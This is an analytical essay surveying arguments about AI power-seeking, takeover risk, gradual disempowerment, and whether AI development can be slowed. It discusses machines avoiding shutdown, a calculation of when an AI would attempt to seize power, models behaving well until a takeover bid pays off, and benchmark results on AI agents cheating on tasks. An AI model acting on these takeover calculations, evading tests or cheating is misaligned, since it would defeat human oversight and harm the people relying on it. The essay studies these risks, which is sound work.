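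Bostrom also argued that intelligence does not determine a machine's goals, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. If both arguments are right, people can expect a superintelligence to seek power, with no guarantee that it will be kind.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) recalls an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine that turns the whole planet, people included, into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without doing anything of the kind. But a mathematician was directing it, and it had no realistic way to take over the planet, so this is a weak test of Minsky's idea.

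Turner and colleagues tried to make the reasoning precise. They modelled an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's power in state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for s, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The average is over all the rewards the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future reward, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. On this definition, an agent is powerful if it could do well whatever its goal.

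A mathematical proof shows that states with more options tend to give more power. Across all the ways of rearranging rewards among the states, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the one with fewer. Being switched off leaves a machine the fewest options, because it then stays in a single state forever. Suppose a machine can either switch itself off or stay on and settle in one of nine other states. If its goals are random, each of the ten states is equally likely to rank highest, so there is a 90% chance that it will choose to stay on.

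### Useful does not mean worth any price

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this shows agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A prediction of takeover needs evidence that machines would care too little about such things to hold back.

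He also questions what the theorem shows about being switched off. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the machine counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and there are nine outside it, the same counting implies a 91% chance that a machine with random goals will choose Dreamland. Either engineers can make machines safe by offering them Dreamland, or counting states is a poor way to predict what machines will do. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second conclusion. His example is a serious problem for the counting argument, but it doesn't affect the simpler point that a machine can't pursue its goals while it is off.

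Another difficulty is that real agents do not get their goals at random. Thorstad imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He values helping most. If his values were rearranged among these four options, a crime would rank first in three quarters of the possible arrangements, but this doesn't make him 75% likely to commit one. His values came from his upbringing, and adding more crimes to the list would not change them. Similarly, a machine's goals depend on how people train it.

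Training can go wrong, however. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of tomatoes it could see that needed water, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys as a goal in itself instead of opening chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence seeking a cure for cancer. It refused and explained why this would be wrong.

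GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understands the moral objection, but weaker evidence of how a more powerful system would act. A system can understand what people value without valuing it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will not make it try to win, even if it fully understands why other players want to.

### What random goals would lead to

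In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligence's desires are effectively random. He proves that in any single choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. This applies to a choice between disempowering humanity and continuing to calculate the digits of π, because the machine might prefer not to interrupt its calculation.

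Gallow does find some biases when a machine has more options or faces a series of choices. If its desires are random, it is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, keep its present desires, or give it more choices later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, challenge the usual argument about keeping desires by denying that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

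A bias towards having more choices differs from a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines a machine that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, so the bias makes it more likely to play, other things being equal. The biases also don't make any particular action likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

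Tarsney replied to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this description, since a machine that survives can still do nothing and let events unfold as they would have without it.

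Most choices close off some options and open others, and then it may be impossible to say which position is more powerful. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, a machine can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one to a half and leave the others at a sixth each. A machine that wants only to avoid one outcome will choose the first position, while a machine that wants only to reach one outcome will choose the second, because it offers a half chance instead of a third. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about what the machine wants.

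Tarsney concludes that the power-seeking argument may be of little use for predicting what a machine will do in a world with many rivals, where bids for power are risky. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of a machine that has a good chance of controlling nearly everything, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the machine's goal.

A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Give the machine's best possible outcome a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. Let q be the score it expects if it behaves, and s its chance of success if it tries to seize absolute power. If failure scores 0 and the machine has no objection to seizing power as such, it gains by trying when

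s > q

Suppose a machine values successfully taking control at 1 and failing at 0. If it expects 0.9 from behaving, it will try to take control only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it expects only 0.01, it will try even with a 2% chance. Developers can raise the value a machine expects from behaving by giving it goals that are easy to satisfy within human rules, and good security lowers its chance of success. But that chance may rise as machines become more capable.

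### Evidence from tests of behaviour

Gallow thinks nobody can settle the matter by reasoning alone, and calls for research into what desires AI systems are likely to have. Tests of their behaviour provide some evidence. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the results of the company's own safety tests. It measured how often AI agents cheated on their tasks across 25 scenarios.

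| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost eighty times the lowest, and two models from the same company differ by a factor of nearly eight. Cheating is evidently not a fixed consequence of being an AI agent. It also does not simply increase with ability, since the model that cheated least is one of the most capable. The models differ in size, age and training, so the rates alone do not show what caused the differences, but they suggest that developers' decisions matter.

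Even a model that rarely cheats can cheat many times if people use it a lot. If each run is independent, a model that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred runs.

These tests also provide little evidence about whether a more capable system would seize power. Present models have almost no chance of succeeding, so s is close to zero. A machine that would try to seize power if its chance of success reached 50% could behave just as well in such tests as one that never would. Carlsmith notes that a machine with long-term goals might behave well long after its release, until a bid for power was worth the risk. More capable machines may also be better at recognising tests. Nobody can safely run the decisive experiment, which would give a machine a real chance to take over.

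### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability of the whole sequence, from building dangerous systems to losing control of them. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

His argument has six steps, all of which must happen by 2070. The middle column gives his probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and the last column gives the running product.

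| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that look attractive but would seek power | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
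| The loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He called the numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. The first step is partly about timing. Someone who is now certain that such systems will be possible and affordable by 2070 but accepts his other figures would get about 8%.

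Other people who used his method got very different results. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3% and later thought 4% more accurate. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* uses a three-step version that Carlsmith had included as a check. Carlsmith's own figures for those steps also give about 5%, but Soares put them at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. The method makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it doesn't show who is right.

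### Why multiplying can give too low a figure

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes full account of the earlier steps. This is hard to do, because the steps often have a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that controlling AI is hard or easy, and that each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Someone who doesn't know which is true should give each step, considered separately, a 50% chance. Multiplying these figures gives 12.5%, but the chance of all three steps happening is 36.5%. It is higher because the first step happening is evidence that control is hard, which raises the chance of the second from 50% to 82%.

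Disaster may also have several routes, and a chain of steps follows only one. If there are four independent routes and each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

Carlsmith acknowledged this and described his result as a lower bound for disasters caused by power-seeking machines. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for cases such as someone building dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. His estimate also excludes disasters that don't involve machines seeking power, such as those in which AI gives the wrong people power.

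The forecaster Eli Lifland raises a related objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that Carlsmith should have asked how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, not just how they could avoid one. Reaching safety may also take several steps. If people must get past five dangers, with a 95% chance of surviving each, they have only a 77% chance of surviving them all.

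None of this shows that the true figure is high. Some events do require many things to go wrong, and a forecaster who estimates the final outcome directly can easily forget this. Carlsmith also worried that he might be overestimating the risk, because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it, and because he thought such specific pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong.

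### What machines need besides intelligence

Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that a trillion dollars' worth of damage would lead to a complete loss of human power. To take control, a machine would still need money, equipment and workers. It might get people to work for it by paying, persuading or threatening them, but some research would take time in laboratories. People would also respond to the damage. After several nuclear accidents, for example, countries such as the United States built and used less nuclear power.

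In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that ability does not quickly turn into power. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society while people remained in charge. They distinguish inventing a method from developing products that use it, and both from the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines, which took decades. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

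Narayanan and Kapoor, like Brooks, expect people to learn from machines' minor failures before trusting them with important jobs. They also want defences that work even if a machine has bad goals, such as monitoring it, limiting its access to other systems and installing automatic shut-offs. All of these reduce s in the earlier calculation.

They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters because, if it is wrong, machines could get human help without earning money or making threats.

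Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They expect rapid progress in AI to continue and think it may automate AI research, but they do not assume that this would produce superintelligence. They still think the speed of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and more open-ended ones. The Riemann proof fits this pattern, since a computer could verify every line. They want governments and other institutions to reform, and they think the most neglected defence is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

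A review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk supports part of their case. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found that few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or people's ability to act. But the review excluded books and reports, where much of the debate takes place. Carlsmith's report, for instance, discusses laboratories, workers, laws and international agreements.

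The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a takeover might not require most of the economy to adopt AI first. Dangerous systems could emerge inside AI companies, which already rely on AI to write much of their code. Institutions slow to adopt AI may also be slow to adopt defences against it. And AI could speed up its own adoption by helping to redesign workplaces, which electricity could not do.

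Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to expect AI to change society more slowly than its abilities alone would suggest. Their argument is less useful for predicting who will hold power once people have adapted.

### Power that people hand over

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, argues that slow adoption of AI is itself dangerous and that humanity could lose control of its future without any machine trying to seize it. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence as institutions come to depend less on people.

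Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who can strike, leave or refuse to fight have some influence even in countries where they cannot vote. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and fights the wars, companies and governments lose much of their reason to consider what people want. These changes can reinforce each other. A company that no longer needs employees can spend its profits on lobbying, and a government that lives on taxes from such companies has less reason to resist that lobbying.

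Duvenaud later described in The Guardian how this might feel. In his account, humanity can lose power without anyone wanting it to. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, he expects companies to stop hiring because they are waiting for next year's better AI workers, and he expects people who still have jobs to spend more of their time accepting suggestions from "reliable, charming and eager-to-please AI assistants".

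Critics of the takeover thesis object that it assumes people will stay passive while machines advance. Kulveit and colleagues predict this passivity and give a cause for it. Suppose a company that keeps its staff has costs of 100, while a rival that automates has costs of 70. A manager who wants to keep the staff may have to dismiss them or lose the business. The staff can object, but a strike does little harm to an employer who no longer needs them. People who have lost the skill to do or check the work will find it harder still to take it back. They may care about the outcome as much as before but have less influence over it.

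People could become cleverer and better informed every year and still lose influence if institutions could get the same work more cheaply from machines.

The prediction is difficult to test in advance. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because their governments depend less on taxing citizens' work. Some political scientists argue that this makes rulers less accountable, though others dispute it. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If the comparison holds, the institutions people have before they lose economic influence may matter a great deal.

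People could also keep control as owners and voters after they stopped working. The law could, for example, give every citizen a share in the machines. But legal rights have to be enforced, and if AI ran the courts, the police and the army, people would depend on machines for that too. Owners who could not understand or judge what their machines were doing would also have little real control over them.

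People's influence may not decline gradually, because it depends on which work they still do as well as how much. If people did only a tenth of the work but nothing could run without it, a strike would still stop everything. Workers could therefore keep most of their bargaining power through a long period of automation, then lose it quickly and with little warning when machines took over the last essential tasks.

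Carlsmith's estimate does not cover this route, because the route does not require a machine that seeks power. Duvenaud does not consider this outcome inevitable, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. He wants people to track AI's influence, regulate it, strengthen their ability to organise, and learn how to steer civilisation as a whole. They will probably find this easier while governments and companies still need them.

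## Whether people can steer or stop the technology

People who fear losing power to machines can try to prevent superintelligence permanently, delay it or change its form. Only prevention would refute the claim that superintelligence is coming. Changing its form could keep machines from taking power even if they surpassed people. For example, developers could build AI that surpasses people at designing drugs but has no goals of its own. A delay would give people time to make such a change, and they may be better prepared by then.

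Many who call AI unstoppable mean only that nobody can prevent it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people cannot prevent the technology but can slow it down. Their plan would slow research, make AI companies disclose more, and spread power across more companies and countries. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) warns against treating a temporary delay as no delay at all.

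### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, conclude that people can restrain a technology only when it has a good substitute. Governments have restricted nuclear power heavily, but they gave up little by doing so because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams also supply energy. Nuclear weapons are far more powerful than any alternative, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. The founders expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons in this respect.

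The comparison is fair, since both technologies use the same physics and appeared within about a decade of each other. But far fewer countries built the bomb than this argument implies. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, nine countries have nuclear weapons, while about two dozen keep some ability to make them.

Experts had expected many more countries to build nuclear weapons. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted building the bomb once it was physically able to. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually did, though South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not. Matthijs Maas, who studies technology and its governance, writes in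 *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Exporters controlled sales of the equipment needed to make them, and countries that cheated risked sanctions or air strikes. Over time, most leaders also came to accept a norm against acquiring the weapons. Asterisk suggests this norm may have mattered most.

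Barnett and colleagues could reply that an ally's protection is a substitute for the bomb. That reply fits Japan and West Germany, but not Sweden, which belonged to no alliance. It also weakens their argument, since the protection existed only because governments decided to offer it. If people can create substitutes, the lack of one today does not show that they cannot restrain a technology later.

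Still, nobody prevented the bomb from being built. Governments limited its spread to new countries, but the existing nuclear powers kept building more. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union together had 57,000 nuclear weapons. The world has survived with nine nuclear powers partly because each has reason to fear retaliation. But if a superintelligence could seize control by itself, limiting the technology to nine countries would not protect anyone, because a single builder would be enough for a takeover.

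However, AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can prevent its spread. Once one country has a working bomb, others know that it is possible and may be able to copy the design, but nobody has a working superintelligence to copy yet.

### Creating a substitute

Drago answers the energy comparison with the example of wind and solar power, which were once too expensive to replace fossil fuels. People who worried about climate change set out to change that. Governments paid subsidies, investors put in money, and engineers made the equipment cheaper as they produced more of it. Renewable energy can now compete with fossil fuels on cost. Drago considers this one of history's most profound examples of differential technological development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others to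 change the outcome.

Drago wants people to do the same with AI, by building systems that compete with full automation. One proposal is a personal AI that learns from what its user knows and acts only for that person. Another is to make small models cheap enough for people to run on their own equipment. He also favours systems that are superhuman in only one field, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

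The comparison with energy has a weakness, because an AI that helps a worker is a different product from one that replaces the worker. Solar panels and coal plants both supply electricity, so buyers could switch without giving anything up once the price fell. If the AI that replaces workers is much cheaper, as in the Mechanize founders' example of the cleaning robots, a subsidy would have to be very large or last indefinitely. Narrow systems avoid some of this difficulty, since a hospital that wants a new drug does not need a machine that can also run a company. But Claude, the model behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is a general-purpose system, so general systems may compete with narrow ones even in specialised fields.

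Drago also thinks there may be little time. People will pay for tools that keep them employable, but only while they have an income. If companies automate too many jobs first, the customers for those tools will disappear. He hopes that scarce researchers will use their bargaining power. As an example of that power, he mentions a researcher who turned down a billion dollars from Meta and accepted only when the company reportedly added another five hundred million. Since he wrote this in October 2025, AI has taken over more of the research, so a researcher who refuses to take part may now delay a project less.

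Differential development can also shorten the delay people need. Suppose that dangerous AI is T years away, that making it safe will take S years of work at the present pace, and that people speed up the safety work by a factor of f. The delay they need is

S/f − T

If dangerous AI is two years away (T = 2) and safety is five years away (S = 5), people need a three-year delay at the present pace. Doubling the pace of safety work would cut that to six months. But AI tools may also speed up dangerous research. If both kinds of work went twice as fast, dangerous AI would be one year away and safety two and a half, so people would need an eighteen-month delay.

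### Other technologies that people held back

Maas has collected about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology, though many still need study. A case is useful evidence about AI only if somebody had a strong incentive to go ahead with the technology.

Human cloning is one of the best-known examples of restraint. Grace observes that countries have barely pursued cloning or the genetic modification of people, although she thinks both would make them more competitive. They held back without an explicit agreement. Someone in China who edited the genes of babies received a prison sentence. But the incentives were weak, because a government would have to wait about twenty years for the children to grow up, and most couples who want a child have other ways to have one.

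More people stood to gain from a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that was killing about 500,000 people a year. Grace reports that the US Food and Drug Administration nevertheless banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Regulators can evidently hold back a very valuable technology for three decades. However, the incentives to develop the vaccine were humanitarian and commercial, and no country would have gained power over its rivals by having it first.

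Guns did offer a strategic advantage, and Maas cites a 250-year ban on them under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth. But the shoguns had already united the country and kept most foreigners out, so they faced few armed rivals until American warships arrived in 1853. That lack of rivals is a reason to doubt that AI companies could do the same. It is a better reason than the one a determinist might give, which is that Japan was a premodern society. Maas's *No True Scotland* argues against excluding evidence on that ground, since nobody has found a principled line between technological societies and others. Maas is right that the date alone should not disqualify Japan.

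Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because a technology that nobody built leaves few traces. But some of his cases may have other explanations. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring, though weak batteries would also explain it.

He also expects AI to be harder to restrain than many earlier technologies. People found it easier to abandon a project when it would earn nothing until completion, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies, by contrast, compete with one another and sell products at every stage.

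However, funding decisions have slowed AI before. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop thinking machines and spent the money on more practical computing. DARPA was not acting out of concern that AI was dangerous, and other organisations later took up the work. The case shows that funders can delay AI, but it does not show that they can agree to prevent it when rivals want it.

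### Restrictions on AI in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it.

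The statement was evidence that people with very different politics could agree on a demand. It was not binding, and development did not slow. A year later METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But an agreement that starts weak can still have an effect later. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at first lacked effective verification, and France and China declined to join. Asterisk likens the early treaty to a white picket fence, but governments strengthened the treaty over the following decades.

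On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, later described the government's approach as a de facto licensing system. The withdrawal supports the AI Futures Project's claim that the US government could already make American companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation".

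The effect was much smaller than the power the government had displayed. Customers lost access to the models for 19 days, but taking a finished model off the market does not stop a company from training the next one. To slow research, officials would also have to know and control what companies did with unreleased models.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns. The halt did not prevent a more advanced Astra from appearing. By December, Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated in only 0.8% of runs. The halt may have helped make that model safer, but there is no comparable figure for GPT-6.1 Astra to check this against.

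### Anthropic's six weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay, according to the report, if safety work has not progressed enough by January.

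The company also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic is using the extra weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, the company will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

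The AI Futures Project modelled the effects of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay.

Amodei wants the law to make companies wait longer, 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly better model to develop its successors. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for both waiting periods.

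| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period can delay a milestone by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. Estimates of this delay are very uncertain, and they assume that companies follow the rule throughout the period of rapid improvement.

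Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days wholly inadequate. He compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude for AI to reach a critical level, in which case waiting 14 days after each would add 84 days.

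Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that the delay is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic told investors in October that it had put off the training run by more than a month. In the post's view, the company did move something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more on 9 November.

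Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but they evidently did not see it as a disaster. A leading company can therefore slow part of its work before its rivals agree to do the same. Lifland's estimates suggest that a slowdown on this scale makes very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

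### Rivals a few months behind

A longer delay by one company or country would give others time to catch up. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public models that companies keep on their own servers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Amodei's estimate of the American lead is longer, and WPXI quotes him as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Raschka's comparison leaves out the stronger models that companies have not released.

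If American companies stopped completely while Chinese developers kept up their present pace, Chinese models would catch up after about three months on Raschka's figure, or as much as a year on Amodei's. After that, a longer American pause would not further delay more capable AI. The size of the lead therefore limits how long one country can delay such AI alone. The delay may be somewhat longer than the lead, because followers learn from the leaders' research and products and would probably advance more slowly without them.

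Open-weight models also make restrictions harder to enforce. The Commerce Department was able to have Anthropic's models withdrawn in June because customers reach them through the company's servers, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. If the lag stays at three months, people will soon be able to run a system about as capable as today's best public models on equipment that no AI company controls.

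### What a joint slowdown would need

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that people can build it safely if they make the right choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that AI development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

Lifland agrees that choices matter but thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. America's lead is much shorter than that, so China would probably have to slow down too. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

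An agreement would be easier to enforce if every developer depended on a few suppliers. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which only special facilities produce. Asterisk suggests that computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, because training a leading model takes large groups of servers that inspectors can find and watch. But the same servers can do harmless work, and it is hard to tell from outside what they are doing. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* adds that states paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies are developing most AI.

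A limit on computing power would also become less effective as methods improved. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability level halved every year, a developer would need only 1/32 as much after five years. Many more organisations could then afford enough of it, and inspectors would have far more buildings to watch.

Each side would also need to verify that the other was complying. Nuclear inspections did this poorly for a long time. Under the basic agreements, countries declare which sites inspectors may examine, and Iraq kept a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data show that outsiders can examine a company's research in some depth, but Anthropic invited METR and redacted much of the evidence before publication. An American or Chinese government that suspected its rival of cheating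 would want access that the rival could not restrict, and neither government would readily grant that access.

Finally, both sides would have to fear the outcome enough to accept these burdens, but they would not have to trust each other. The think tank CNAS pointed out in a 2022 report that even in total war, enemies have sometimes refrained from using certain weapons. Fear of nuclear weapons grew after people learned what had happened in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and governments tightened export controls after India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

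AI had its own warnings in 2026, when, according to KTVU, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems. Support for a more cautious approach grew, and several leading companies signed an agreement with President Trump to police their own models. But the break-ins did little harm compared with Hiroshima, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first great AI failure to leave nobody able to learn from it.

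According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, the US and Chinese governments both recognise the risks of advanced AI, but neither is willing to slow its pursuit of technological leadership. Each currently seems more worried about the other taking the lead than about AI itself.

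## How belief in inevitability affects what people do

A government that expects its rival to race towards advanced AI has a reason to race as well. Predictions about AI can therefore change what happens, unlike predictions about the Sun running out of fuel. Critics say that people who call superintelligence inevitable are excusing themselves from responsibility for it and helping to bring it about.

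### Inevitability as an excuse

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who built ELIZA, called inevitability a myth that tranquillises the conscience, because people who truly believe in it no longer feel responsible for what they do. *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, published in the technology and culture newsletter *The Convivial Society*, takes up his argument. According to the piece, people still have choices about AI but need courage to make them, and may find it convenient to imagine that they have none.

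People often excuse building a harmful technology by saying that somebody will build it anyway, so it might as well be them. Real Life's *Fair Warning* gives the example of researchers who tried to develop algorithms for identifying people's sexual orientation. In a 1985 interview, Weizenbaum called such reasoning absurd and compared it to a man excusing a rape by saying that rapes happen every day and that someone else would commit this one if he did not.

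The comparison is meant to shock, but its point holds even if the technology is inevitable. People are responsible for harm they do, even if someone else was ready to do the same. This argument is weaker against a developer who expects to build the technology more safely than a rival would, because that developer claims to be reducing the harm. Critics then have to ask whether the claim is true and whether adding another competitor makes the others hurry.

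In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000), a pioneer of virtual reality, argued with colleagues who thought computers might overwhelm humanity by about 2020. He agreed that huge and sudden changes were coming, but said that whatever happened would be "the responsibility of individual people who do specific things". He called treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy".

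Lanier gave the example of credit ratings. Americans borrowed money they did not need because they knew the rating programs would reward them for it. The programs then seemed to judge people well only because people had changed their behaviour to suit the programs. Lanier also expected software to remain too poor for computers to become superintelligent engineers. That forecast looks much weaker now that AI writes most of Google's production code, but his point that people are responsible for these systems does not depend on the forecast, since people decided to build and use them.

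Drago calls the belief he is attacking "technocalvinism", after the sixteenth-century theologian John Calvin, who taught that God decides before people are born who will be saved and who will be damned. Drago thinks the Mechanize founders see technology's course as similarly predetermined and conclude that nobody is to blame for speeding up its harmful effects. He also argues that believers in destiny rarely act as if they believed in it, because if their cause were truly inevitable, they wouldn't need to do anything to advance it. Calvin preached constantly to convert people. Karl Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start it. Mechanize has to recruit scarce engineers.

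This last step does not necessarily follow, because someone can believe an outcome is certain and still work to make it happen sooner or to profit from it. Mechanize's founders say the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to begin it. But that makes them responsible for hastening it. If a company brings full automation forward by five years, it cannot use inevitability to excuse what happens to people during those five years.

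### How a prediction can help itself come true

O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) describes a process he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". Investors put money into AI companies because they think human-level AI is near. Researchers join those companies because they think the future is being built there, and governments put off regulation because they don't want to handicap their own industry. Other kinds of AI research lose money and staff. Progress then speeds up in the predicted direction, which makes the prediction more convincing to the next investor.

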